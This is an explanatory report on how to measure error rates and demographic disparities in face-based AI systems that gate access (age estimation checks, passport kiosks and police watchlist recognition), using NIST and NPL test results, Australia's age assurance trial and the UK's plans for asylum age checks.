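# Measuring subgroup error rates in AI classifiers that control access

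## How a classifier controls access and how its errors are counted

An AI classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories. Some classifiers control access, meaning that their output determines whether a person can enter a website, pass a border kiosk or walk down a street without being approached by police. A gate is any point where such an output admits, stops or diverts someone. At a gate that checks faces, software turns a picture into a number, either an estimated age or a measure of similarity to another picture, and compares it with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes.

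Many of these systems make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate between groups at the same threshold. Much of the public evidence on such differences comes from two measurement institutes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face software that developers submit, and the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Classifiers that control access are becoming common. Several US states now require websites to check ages, and NIST says age estimation software could control access to alcohol sales and adult material online. In England and Wales, 13 of the 43 police forces were using live face recognition by March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and the government plans a national rollout.

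### Three gates

Suppose a woman of 24 wants to open an account on a website for adults. She takes a selfie, and an algorithm estimates from the photo that she is 23. Because age estimates are often wrong by several years, operators usually set the threshold at a "challenge age" above the legal limit and ask anyone who seems younger to prove their age some other way. For a legal limit of 18, a challenge age of 25 is common, according to Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's continuing test of age estimation. The woman's estimated age is below 25, so the site stops her and offers a fallback, which might be to upload her driving licence. She gets in a few minutes later, but has had to share a document she might have preferred to keep private. Handing over a document carries a privacy risk. Biometric Update's *Increasing adoption forces facial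 age estimation to retread familiar debates* discusses a data breach at a partner of the chat platform Discord, which hit an appeals system, not the age estimation system.

Matching a face to an identity document works differently. Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint researcher at NIST, described his own experience of this in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*. After a transatlantic flight, he stood at an airport kiosk that photographed him to compare his face with his passport picture. The software converts each photo into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and computes a similarity score from the two templates. If the score exceeds the threshold, the gate opens. Fiumara was rejected at several kiosks before he got through at one in a corner, where less light reflected off his shaved head. He could try again after a rejection, and if the last attempt had failed too, he would presumably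 have joined the ordinary queue for an officer.

When a man walks past a police camera on a shopping street, the software finds his face in the video, makes a template and compares it with the templates on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If no score reaches the threshold, the system deletes his image and he never learns that he was checked. If one does, the system raises an alert. Under the College of Policing's guidance to UK forces, *Key performance metrics* (2022), an operator then assesses the alert and passes it to an officer on the street, who makes the final decision on whether to approach. Human judgement is the fallback at this gate, and it comes before the stop. If the operator and the officer both accept a wrong match, the man has to clear up the mistake himself.

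Thresholds in different systems have no common scale, because each vendor defines its own similarity score. POST reports that some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while police have run a rival product from Corsight at 55. Neither number can be interpreted without the error rates at that threshold.

### Errors and their denominators

A gate can fail in two ways. It makes a false pass when it admits someone it should have stopped, such as the 16-year-old boy on the adult website. It makes a false block when it stops or diverts someone it should have admitted, as happened to the 24-year-old and to Fiumara. Test reports seldom use these terms and instead give a different pair of technical rates for each kind of gate. Each rate is a fraction, and its denominator matters as much as its numerator.

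| Gate | Rate | What testers count | What they divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | False positive rate (FPR) | People under the legal limit with an estimated age at or above the challenge age | All people under the limit in the test |
| Age check | False negative rate (FNR) | People at or over the limit with an estimated age below the challenge age | All people at or over the limit in the test |
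| Face against document | False match rate (FMR) | Pairs of photos of different people that score at or above the threshold | All different-person pairs |
| Face against document | False non-match rate (FNMR) | Pairs of photos of the same person that score below the threshold | All same-person pairs |
| Watchlist | False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people not on the list that still return a candidate | All searches for people not on the list |
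| Watchlist | True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Searches for people on the list that return the right person | All searches for people on the list |

TPIR is a success rate, so the share of listed people whom the system misses is 100% minus TPIR.

Each of these rates is calculated over only some of the cases a classifier handles. An age check with an FPR of 5% lets through 5% of the minors who try it, and those it lets through may be a tiny or a large share of all visitors, depending on how many minors turn up. FMR and FNMR are calculated over comparisons rather than people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) counted walks past a camera. Its 401 volunteers made nearly 4,000 passages, with most walking by ten times. At a threshold of 55, the software raised seven false alerts, all caused by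 three people.

An error rate can also leave some people out, because algorithms sometimes fail to process a photo. In the tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, one age estimator from the company Jumio failed on 4.3% of the border-crossing photos of 18- to 24-year-olds. At a real gate, those travellers would have received no estimate and needed the fallback, however low the error rate was for everyone else. For face search, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tell testers to combine such failures with the recognition errors before comparing algorithms.

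Public argument over police facial recognition is often about which denominator to use. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct and ten, or about 0.5%, were wrong. The same briefing gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which makes sense only if the ten are a share of all the faces that passed the cameras, roughly three million. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, objects to counting errors as a share of all faces because it makes the technology look more accurate. It prefers the share of alerts that were wrong, which it puts at 89.9% for South Wales Police (2,825 false matches out of 3,140). Both measures are legitimate, since the share of faces shows how likely a passer-by is to be wrongly flagged and the share of alerts shows how far an officer should trust an alert. The share of alerts that are wrong also depends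 on how many wanted people walk past.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

In testing, a positive is a result indicating that the software detected what it checks for. For an age check, this means the person was classified as old enough, and for a face matcher, it means two images were classified as showing the same face. Whether a positive helps the person being checked depends on whether the system grants or denies access in response.

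| Gate | "False positive" | Who bears it | "False negative" | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | A minor gets in (false pass) | The minor, whom the rule protects | An adult must prove their age (false block) | The adult stopped |
| Face against document | An impostor gets in (false pass) | Third parties: the document's rightful holder and the gate's operator | The rightful holder fails to get in (false block) | The holder stopped |
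| Watchlist | An innocent passer-by sets off an alert (false block) | The passer-by stopped, and a third party: the listed person whom the system logs as present | A listed person goes unnoticed (false pass) | The people whom the watchlist is meant to protect |

A false alert can put a listed person on record at a place they never visited. NPL therefore names such people as a separate class with an interest in the system's accuracy.

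The effect of a false positive in face search depends on how the search is used. Grother and colleagues point out that a building can use face search to open a door to anyone enrolled in its database, without a card or a name. A false positive there admits a stranger. In a casino that searches for banned gamblers, a false positive wrongly flags a guest as banned. Errors also vary in severity. A person whose phone rejects them can try again, but Grother and colleagues warn that a false match in surveillance or in a search for visa fraud could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

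Age checks can also control access to things other than websites. UK officials are exploring facial age estimation for unaccompanied asylum seekers whose age is in doubt. POST notes that a child mistaken for an adult may lose safeguarding protections, while an adult mistaken for a child may pose a risk to the children placed with them. The government's guide, *Facial age estimation using AI to support initial age decisions*, presents the estimate as extra information to support a human decision, not replace it.

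News reports often use "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite way from NIST. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, wrote that Google accepts an identity document or a selfie when its age model "produced a false positive". The people who need that remedy are adults whom the model took for minors, which NIST would call false negatives. PPC Land's usage is defensible because Google's model looks for minors, so "minor" is its positive result. But a reader who applies that usage to a NIST table will mistake a system that admits many children for one that wrongly blocks many adults. A developer quoted in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem* used a clearer term, false underage detections. When a report gives only "false positives", or the even less informative "accuracy", a reader still needs to find out whether people were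 wrongly admitted or wrongly blocked.

### Moving the threshold

An operator can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other kind. Measured error rates, applied to a hypothetical group of 1,000 people at an age check, show the size of this tradeoff. The legal limit is 18. Two hundred of the people are 17, and the other 800 are adults spread evenly over the ages from 18 to 71. The British company Yoti submitted the algorithm to NIST in July 2025, and Hanaoka and colleagues measured its error rates on well-lit photos from US immigration offices.

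| Challenge age | 17-year-olds admitted, out of 200 | Adults stopped, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 (6.7%) | 74 (9.2%) |
| 28 | 4 (1.9%) | 122 (15.2%) |

Raising the challenge age by three years keeps out nine more minors but requires 48 more adults to show documents. A better algorithm could both admit fewer minors and challenge fewer adults. With this one, the operator can reduce one error only by increasing the other, and testing cannot determine how many adults it is worth inconveniencing to keep out one minor.

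At a document gate, a higher threshold also means fewer false passes and more false blocks, because it makes matching harder for both impostors and rightful holders. At a watchlist the effect is the opposite, with fewer false blocks and more false passes. When NPL raised Corsight's threshold from 45 to 63, with 180,000 faces on the list, the share of passages by unlisted people that set off an alert fell from 1.2% to zero, and the share of listed people the system recognised fell from 93.8% to 83.1%. A stricter threshold therefore wrongly stops fewer people at a watchlist but more people at an age check. Some police searches set the threshold at zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to examine. FPIR is then 100% by design, and any difference between groups has to come from the human reviewers.

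### What an overall rate can hide

The 6.7% in the example is an average over both sexes and six regions of birth. The Yoti algorithm's false positive rates for 17-year-old boys average about 2% across the six regions. If the 1,000 visitors are 500 males and 500 females, with 100 of the 17-year-olds in each half, an overall rate of 6.7% implies a rate of about 11% for girls. Of the 13 minors who get in, two are boys and 11 are girls. The website therefore protects girls much less well than its operator would believe from the overall rate.

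The overall rate hides a group's high error rate even more when that group is small. Suppose most of the site's young visitors are male, and the 200 minors are 180 boys and 20 girls. At the same rates, about four boys and two girls get in, and the overall false positive rate drops to 3%. The system now looks twice as good, but only the mix of visitors has changed, and a girl is as likely to get through as before. A test therefore has to compute each group's rate from that group's own denominator.

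Watchlists show the same pattern. With Corsight's threshold at 50, NPL measured an FPIR of 0.52% across all its volunteers, but 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers of either sex. Ten people produced all 21 false alerts, so the figure for Black women is rough.

A tester can also hide a difference between groups unintentionally. Nearly all working systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone, but Grother and colleagues complain that many academic studies instead fix the false positive rate and report the resulting false negative rates. This amounts to giving each group its own threshold. The results then show no gap in false positives, although the gap remains in the real system, and the reported false negative rates are wrong for that system too. Grother and colleagues recommend reporting both error rates for every group at the threshold in use, and they found that few studies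 did so as of 2019.

### One face or two

An age estimator analyses a single face. Its developers train it on photos of people whose ages they know, and the operator can delete the picture once the software has produced an estimate. Face recognition compares two pictures, one of them stored from an earlier encounter, and its developers train it on photos labelled by identity. An age check can wrongly admit a girl because she looks older than she is, whereas face recognition can wrongly accept an impostor because it rates two people's faces as similar, so the age, sex and ancestry of both people affect the result. Face recognition may therefore often confuse members of a group whose ages an estimator judges accurately.

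Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that commercial software was poor at classifying the gender of Black women from a photo. This task analyses a single face rather than comparing faces, so neither study tested face recognition, yet people have widely cited both as proof that face recognition is biased. Grother and colleagues correct this error but still warn, based on the studies, that group membership can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that software from different developers varies greatly.

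Age estimators are also more sensitive than recognition algorithms to expression, lighting and the angle of the head. Recognition algorithms are now largely unaffected by these, because a person's identity stays fixed while they change. When NIST staff ran several age estimators on a one-minute phone video of a 58-year-old colleague, the estimates moved by a few years from frame to frame as he talked, frowned or took off his glasses.

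How groups rank by error rate can also differ between face matching and age checks. In the 2019 tests of one-to-one matching, false match rates were generally lowest for people born in Eastern Europe and among the highest for people born in East Asia, East Africa and West Africa. Hanaoka and colleagues tested an age-check algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics at a challenge age of 25. It wrongly admitted 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with about 1.4% of those born in East Asia and 2% of those born in Eastern Europe, two rates too close to tell apart given their margins of error.

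## Choosing the groups, the people and the images to test on

NIST could discover that Innovatrics's algorithm admitted 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa because it had photos of such girls, knew their dates of birth and counted them separately. Before computing any error rate, an auditor decides which photos to use, what to record about the people in them and which groups to count separately. A test of any size will miss a failure in a group that it leaves out or doesn't count separately.

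### Sex, age and ancestry

Most identity records state a person's sex and date of birth, so testers can usually break down their results by sex and age. In the tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, most algorithms estimated women's ages less accurately than men's. Errors also tended to grow with age, because older people vary widely in how old they look for their age.

Grouping people by ancestry is harder, because an auditor wants to know about appearance and the records contain only a label. US mugshots come with one of five race labels defined in an FBI standard. Hanaoka and colleagues had these labels for almost 1.5 million people but didn't use them because they considered the labels unreliable. Mislabelling tends to make a real difference look smaller. Suppose an age check wrongly admits 2% of minors in one group and 10% in another group of the same size, and a fifth of each group are mislabelled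 as belonging to the other. The measured rates will be 3.6% and 8.4%, so a fivefold difference will look like a little over twofold.

NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Immigration records include it, and for some countries it is a fairly good guide to ancestry. NIST pooled 34 such countries into six regions (East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South-East Asia and South Asia), which gave it larger samples and shorter tables. It left out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the UK, France and the US.

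Hanaoka and colleagues admit that the proxy is crude. Their West African group combines eight countries, and Nigeria alone has Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller peoples. The exclusions cause a more practical problem, because a Black girl born in Birmingham belongs to none of the six groups, although a British website will have far more visitors like her than visitors born in Benin. The site's operator has to assume that the results for girls born in West Africa apply to her too, which is reasonable, but NIST's test cannot confirm it.

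### Skin tone

Many AI researchers group faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. Dermatologists designed it to describe how easily skin burns in the sun. Hanaoka and colleagues refuse to use it, partly because it measures pigmentation poorly. A doctor is also supposed to assign the type by examining the patient, whereas the same person can look darker in one photo than in another, depending on the light, the camera's settings and the screen.

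Their main objection is that skin tone is only one feature among many. A neural network trained to guess ages will use whatever facial features help, which may include cheekbones, eyelids or freckles, so a test that groups faces by skin tone alone could miss the features the network relies on. In face recognition, false match rates are high for people born in both West Africa and China, which skin tone cannot explain. NIST attributes the pattern to training data with too few faces from some ethnic groups.

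These are good reasons not to guess skin tone from archived photos, but weaker reasons not to measure it at all. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) sent 363 volunteers through 11 commercial face-capture systems and used photos taken under controlled conditions to estimate how much light each face reflected. Volunteers with darker skin had slower transactions and lower match scores, and reflectance predicted both better than self-reported race did. The effect almost disappeared with the most accurate system, which suggests that it came largely from how the other systems captured images. Hanaoka and colleagues themselves accept that skin tone affects false negatives in face recognition because it can make faces harder to photograph.

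The best variable depends on the suspected fault. If a camera underexposes dark faces, measuring skin tone will show this most clearly. If the training data lacked faces from some part of the world, birthplace or ancestry is more likely to reveal the gap. A trial with volunteers can record both, and a skin measurement also works for the girl from Birmingham.

### Combined groups and *Gender Shades*

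Reporting results by sex and then separately by region can still hide the people whom a system fails most. Innovatrics's algorithm wrongly admitted 17% of the girls born in East Africa but only about 2% of the boys. A table by region would average the two into a rate near 10%, and a table by sex would average these girls with girls from regions where the algorithm does well.

An auditor cannot guess in advance which group a classifier will serve worst. In *FATE*, a set of slides on the NIST tests, Hanaoka (2025) reported the lowest average error for East European men (1.8 years) and the highest for East African women (3.3 years). Yet an algorithm submitted in 2023 by the German company Dermalog did worst on East European girls. At a challenge age of 25, it admitted 31% of 17-year-old girls from that region, compared with 4% of 17-year-old boys. The only safe course is to compute error rates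 for every combination of demographic traits that the sample can support.

This practice owes a great deal to *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the two MIT studies of gender classification. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that about 80% of the faces in one standard test set and 86% in another had lighter skin. They therefore built their own set of 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each face by sex and Fitzpatrick skin type, and used it to test gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The worst of the three misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

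Those numbers are for 2017 products and don't indicate the error rate of today's age checks or face matchers. NIST would also object to the set because the researchers judged skin type from photos, and because official portraits of politicians include no teenagers. *Gender Shades* influenced method by showing that a tester could collect a balanced set on purpose instead of accepting whatever faces were available, and that crossing two variables could expose a failure that neither revealed alone. It also named the three vendors it tested. In the second MIT study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three had cut their error on darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

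### Wrong birth dates and wrong names

An age test compares an estimate with a recorded age, so it counts an error in the record as an error by the algorithm. Suppose an estimator admits 2% of true 17-year-olds, but 1% of the people recorded as 17 are actually about 30. If it admits 90% of those adults, the measured false positive rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 90%, or 2.9%, which is nearly 50% higher than the true rate.

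The distortion is worse when records are less reliable for one group than for another. If 3% of a second group's records are wrong in the same way, its measured rate will be 4.6%, and an auditor will report a large disparity even though the algorithm produces none. Several of the East African countries in NIST's set don't register births consistently, so bad records may well have inflated the 17% figure. But they are unlikely to account for most of it, because the boys come from the same countries and the algorithm admitted very few of them. It is hard to see why only the girls' birth dates would be wrong.

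Records can also be correct but too imprecise. NIST's mugshot records give only the year of birth. Someone born in 2002 and photographed in 2020 may have been 17 or 18, which is the distinction an age check has to make. NIST's other three archives give the full date.

Without outside evidence, an auditor may be unable to tell a wrong birth date from a biased algorithm. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures, taken between 2001 and 2023, to see how age estimates change as one person ages. Six algorithms all overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and often by the same amount over the whole period. A wrong birth date would produce the same pattern. Hanaoka and colleagues could rule this out because Kalina's date of birth is public, but they cannot check the birth dates of millions of strangers in the same way.

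A test of face matching needs photos filed under the right names, just as a test of age estimation needs correct birth dates. If an office has filed one traveller under two names, the test will record a false match when the software correctly recognises him. If it has filed two travellers under one name, the test will record a false non-match when the software correctly tells them apart. Modern algorithms make so few false matches that a few filing errors of the first kind can noticeably inflate the measured rate.

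### Four archives of photographs

NIST tests age estimators on about 11.5 million photos from four US government archives. The last three columns of the table give the mean absolute error (MAE) for people aged 18 to 24. MAE is the average gap in years between estimated and true age. The Yoti algorithm is the one the company submitted in July 2025.

| Archive | How the photos were taken | Photos | Yoti | Jumio | Cognitec |
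|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | By US police after an arrest, with standard equipment | 1.5 million | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Immigration applications | At interviews in US immigration offices, with dedicated lighting and a plain background | 1.1 million | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Visas | At US consulates in Mexico, some by photographing a printed photo | 6.2 million | 3.1 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Border crossings | By an officer pointing a webcam at a traveller | 2.7 million | 4.3 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

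The Yoti and Cognitec algorithms are about equally accurate on mugshots, but on border photos Yoti's mean absolute error is more than a year larger than Cognitec's. An operator who looked only at the mugshot results would miss this difference. The mean absolute error of an algorithm from Brno University of Technology rises from 2.8 years on mugshots to 10.5 years on visa photos.

Border photos are difficult because officers take them in a hurry, travellers turn their heads by up to 45 degrees, and a bright background can leave the face dark. The pupils are on average only 38 pixels apart, compared with 69 in the visa photos. The gap between the first and last rows also reflects differences in who was photographed. Men make up 72% of the mugshots, for example, and most algorithms do better on men. The fairer comparison is between application and border photos, which Hanaoka and colleagues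 treat as showing the same population. Yoti's error is one year higher on the border photos, and Jumio's is 2.2 years higher.

None of the four archives consists of selfies, which are what a website's age check receives. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported in January 2026 that Robin Tombs, Yoti's chief executive, argues that mugshots come closest. He cited an MAE of 1.71 years for a newer Yoti algorithm, measured on white men aged 18 to 30 whose pupils were 120 to 199 pixels apart. Tombs may be right about resolution, but a police photographer can correct the lighting, whereas a teenager may take a selfie in a dim bedroom. His figure is also for sharp photos of white adult men, a favourable case on every count, so an operator could not use it to predict errors on 17-year-old girls.

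Hanaoka expected NIST to add a set of sharper images and a new global set covering all ages during 2025. NIST (2026) still describes the same four archives as the main basis of the evaluation on its results page for an algorithm from the American company Bynn, a page it last updated in July.

### Uneven ages and missing photos

A test set with many 14-year-olds makes any age check look good, since few 14-year-olds pass for 25. With a challenge age of 25, one algorithm from the American company ROC wrongly admitted 2.0% of 14-year-olds, 3.7% of 15-year-olds, 6.3% of 16-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds. Its pooled false positive rate is 5.6% if the test set has equal numbers of each age. The rate falls to 3.4% if 70% of the minors are 14 and the rest are split evenly among the other three ages, and rises to 8.4% if 70% are 17 and the rest are split the same way.

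Differences in age can also make error rates differ between groups. If the girls in a test set are mostly 17 and the boys mostly 14, the girls will have a much higher false positive rate even when the algorithm's errors do not depend on sex. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that such imbalances affect the pooled rates from their own archives, and they recommend testing a working system on the mix of ages and sexes expected among its users. Where that is impossible, a tester can compute a rate for each year of age and weight it by the share of visitors expected to be that age. NIST has tried this by assuming that 60% of 17-year-olds but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds would attempt to get past an age check, an assumption it calls imprecise.

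Leaving out photos that the software cannot process also distorts results. The MAE of 5.6 years for Jumio's estimator excludes the border photos on which it failed. Some developers may also build in a filter that rejects poor photos, which would lower the MAE by discarding the hardest cases. Suppose 1,000 adults go through an age check. The software fails on 50 of them and wrongly estimates that 95 of the remaining 950 are below the challenge age. A tester who ignores the failures will report a false negative rate of 10%, but 145 of the 1,000 adults (14.5%) have to use the fallback. If failures are more common in one group, for instance because of dark skin and bad lighting, leaving them out understates how often people in that group have to use the fallback.

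Testers sometimes discard photos. NIST removed border photos in which a face recognition program found more than one face, usually because someone was standing behind the traveller. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but friends commonly lean into photos taken on a phone, and an operator needs to know how the product handles those photos.

### Archives, volunteers and real visitors

The great strengths of tests on stored photos are their size and repeatability. NIST can run every new algorithm on the same millions of faces, and developers cannot train on the photos because NIST keeps them private. But NIST tests a prototype of one component. At a real gate, a person can move closer to the light and try again, or hold up a picture of an older brother. Hanaoka and colleagues do not measure the effects of either, and they also exclude cosmetics and disguises.

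A staged trial tests the complete system on volunteers. The staff can check each volunteer's documents, measure skin tone, control the lighting and see what happens after a rejection. NPL ran one by having volunteers walk past a police camera. Staged trials cost far more per face, so the samples are small. Volunteers are also usually cooperative and know they are in a test, so they may behave differently from a 15-year-old who badly wants to get into an adult website.

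Data from live use covers the people and conditions the system must handle, but it seldom includes people's true ages. When the system lets a minor through, the operator does not learn that she was a minor. Adults whom the system blocks reveal their ages if they show a document, but many will leave instead, and how many leave may differ between groups. An operator who counts only successful appeals will therefore underestimate false blocks, especially among people who lack documents.

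A test on archived photos can cover only some of what a provider should assess under the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms. According to the summary in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), a provider should judge a method's accuracy separately from its reliability, meaning whether it works consistently in real conditions. The provider must also consider how easily minors can get round the method and whether it disadvantages people because of characteristics such as disability, ethnic origin or gender.

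### Australia's trial

Australia's government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025), a large staged trial, before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-checking products, ran the trial. It examined products from 48 suppliers, including document checks, parental controls and age estimation from faces, and more than 1,000 school pupils tried some of them. The trial team concluded that age checks could work in Australia without undue damage to privacy, although no single method suited every use.

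The team found that most face estimators performed broadly consistently across groups, though accuracy was lower for older adults, for people who were not white, and for girls and women close to an age limit. The team also warned that developers' training data contained too few Indigenous people. Suppliers acknowledged the gap and promised to fill it.

Critics focused on errors near the age limit. In June 2025 the broadcaster ABC reported from early results that face estimation placed only 85% of pupils within 18 months of their true age, which is a wide margin when the law distinguishes 15 from 16. The trial team answered that an estimate should serve as a first filter, with a second check for anyone near the limit. That answer is reasonable only if the second check works well, and many 16-year-olds have no driving licence or passport to show.

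The trial may also have included too few Indigenous children. They make up roughly 6% of Australian pupils. If they took part in that proportion, a trial of 1,000 pupils would include about 60 of them, and dividing those by sex and six years of age would leave about five in each group, too few to measure an error rate. The finding that most products were broadly consistent is therefore weak evidence for Indigenous children, the group the trial team was most worried about. It also matters that the company running the trial makes its money by certifying the kind of products it was assessing, although its staff also have more practice at testing them than almost anyone else.

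### Asylum seekers of disputed age

The UK's plan to estimate the ages of young asylum seekers poses all of these problems. Officials already make such judgements by eye. In the year to March 2026 they assessed more than 6,400 people at the border who said they were children, and found 43% to be adults (Winson, 2026, *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border*). Under current policy, officers must treat a person who claims to be a child as one unless two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone significantly over 18 (Jha, 2026, *Classified Before Heard*). The person cannot appeal and can only challenge the decision through judicial review.

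Facial age estimation is not yet used in these decisions. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, said in May 2026 that it was not using the technology in the immigration system. The Home Office has chosen Cognitec, a company in Dresden, as its supplier, according to *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with WIRED and *The Independent*. As of November 2026, Jha described a schedule in which testing would run through 2026 and use at the border would begin in 2027.

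Cognitec's algorithm is among the best in the table above, with an MAE of 3.1 years even on border photos. That accuracy may not hold for asylum seekers. NIST's border photos show travellers entering the US, few of whom have spent months on the road or crossed the Channel by small boat. Hanaoka and colleagues say an estimator has to cope with variations such as sun-damaged skin. Their 34 countries include Afghanistan, Sudan and Vietnam, but not Eritrea, Iran, Iraq or Syria, where many of Britain's asylum seekers come from.

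The threshold also differs. Cognitec's algorithm classified 0.5% of boys aged 14 to 17 as 25 or over on application photos and 5.1% on border photos. Officials checking whether someone is over 18 may not have the seven-year margin between 18 and 25 to protect children from errors, and many more 16- and 17-year-olds will appear to be adults. POST reports that accuracy is lowest at ages of about 16 to 18, where even the best systems have an average error of about 2.5 years.

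According to Jha, Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office evaluation and found that the system tested classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when given poor images like those taken at borders. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) adds that the system performed worse on some groups in the tests, notably Africans.

A better test would need asylum seekers whose true ages are known. Finding them is the greatest difficulty, because asylum seekers frequently arrive without official identity documents, according to the Home Office's guide to the technology. Testers could use officers' decisions about age instead, but these are often wrong. Jha cites an official inspection of 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people in that sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults,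 and found that 22 were children. Those 29 may not be typical, since doubtful cases are more likely to reach a local authority. Still, a test that took the officers' first decisions as the truth would reward software for repeating their mistakes. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, interviewed an asylum seeker from central Africa who said officers had told him that he was 26 and too tall to be 16. If software estimated from his photo that he was 16, such a test would count that as a ten-year error.

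The local authorities' fuller assessments would be a better reference, but still an uncertain one. Testers could also recruit young people with sound birth records from the same countries and photograph them with the border's cameras. Their ages would be reliable, but the photographs would not capture the effects of the journey.

In reply to critics, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED, in *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, that officials will always treat people as children when their age is uncertain, until a further assessment. This protects a child only if officers are still uncertain after seeing the software's age estimate, which testing the software alone cannot show. The Home Office would have to test officers and software together, comparing officers' decisions with and without the estimate for each nationality and sex.

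In June 2026, EIN, an immigration law information service, reported that a consortium of children's charities had called for independent validation and transparent testing before any use at the border. In October, the campaign group Foxglove was still pressing the Home Secretary to publish the official impact assessments.

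## Testing an age check at the threshold in use

Once a tester has suitable photos with reliable ages, they apply the operator's own decision rule to them. Vendors often advertise how close their estimates come to people's true ages, but this is a poor guide to how often that rule will admit minors or stop adults.

### The challenge-age rule

Take a legal limit of 18, which Hanaoka and colleagues call L, and a challenge age, T, of 25. The site admits anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more and sends everyone else to the fallback, even someone estimated at 24.9. The legal limit plays no part in this decision. Only the tester needs it, to calculate the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR):

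FPR = (1/N) × Σ H(â − T), for the N people whose true age is below L

FNR = 1 − (1/N) × Σ H(â − T), for the N people whose true age is L or above

Here â is a person's estimated age, and H is 1 when the number in brackets is zero or more and 0 when it is negative, so the sum counts the people who get in.

The seven years between L and T act as a buffer, so a 17-year-old gets in only if the software overestimates her age by more than seven years. But a 20-year-old woman whose age the software estimates correctly counts as a false negative, because the law allows her in and the site stops her. Hanaoka and colleagues reject the argument that testers should discount such cases because people between 18 and 25 should expect a challenge. They reason that operators need a challenge rule only because the technology is imperfect.

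The exact wording of the rule can affect the error rate. NIST lets developers submit a second function that answers yes or no instead of giving an age. The French company Unissey wrote one that answered yes only to estimates above 25, although the rule also admits people estimated at exactly 25. Because Unissey's software estimates ages in whole years, this amounted to a challenge age of 26, and the false positive rate for girls aged 14 to 17 fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. An operator comparing the two figures could have mistaken the stricter threshold for a better algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues have found no evidence that a purpose-built yes-or-no classifier does better than an age estimate with a threshold.

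### Why the average error misleads

In the same notation, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |â − a|, where a is the true age. Suppose two estimators each assess the same ten 17-year-olds. The first is wrong by three years on all ten, so it never estimates an age above 20. The second is exactly right on eight and estimates the other two as 32. Both have an MAE of three years, but at a challenge age of 25 the first admits nobody and the second admits two. False passes come from large overestimates, and an estimator can make a few of these and still have a low MAE if its other errors are small.

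Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the error. An estimator that adds three years to everyone's age has the same MAE as one that subtracts three years, but the first will admit more minors and challenge fewer adults.

Both problems could affect real products. On the application photos from US immigration offices, three algorithms in NIST's August 2025 edition had an MAE of 3.7 years for girls aged 14 to 17. At a challenge age of 25, the algorithm from the Taiwanese company Cyberlink admitted 2.3% of the girls, the Czech Technical University's 10.0%, and Unissey's 12.7%. Ranking algorithms by MAE can even put them in the wrong order. Yoti's 2023 algorithm had an MAE of 3.4 years for these girls and admitted 9.0% of them, while one from the Lithuanian company Nominder had a larger MAE of 3.9 years but admitted only 2.1%.

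Hanaoka and colleagues use MAE as their primary measure of accuracy but warn that it is unsuitable for judging age checks. MAE still features in publicity about the tests. Biometric Update's article on the February 2026 edition, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, highlighted that ROC's new algorithm had the lowest MAE of all for South Asian women, at 2.5 years. That is an achievement, but an operator cannot work out from it how many 17-year-old South Asian girls the algorithm would admit.

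### False passes rise with age

The older a minor is, the smaller the overestimate needed to get in. At a challenge age of 25, the software must overestimate a 14-year-old's age by more than ten years to admit them, but a 20-year-old's by only a little over four. At that threshold, ROC's 2023 algorithm admitted 2.0% of 14-year-olds, 10.3% of 17-year-olds, 13.8% of 18-year-olds, 21.6% of 19-year-olds and 29.5% of 20-year-olds.

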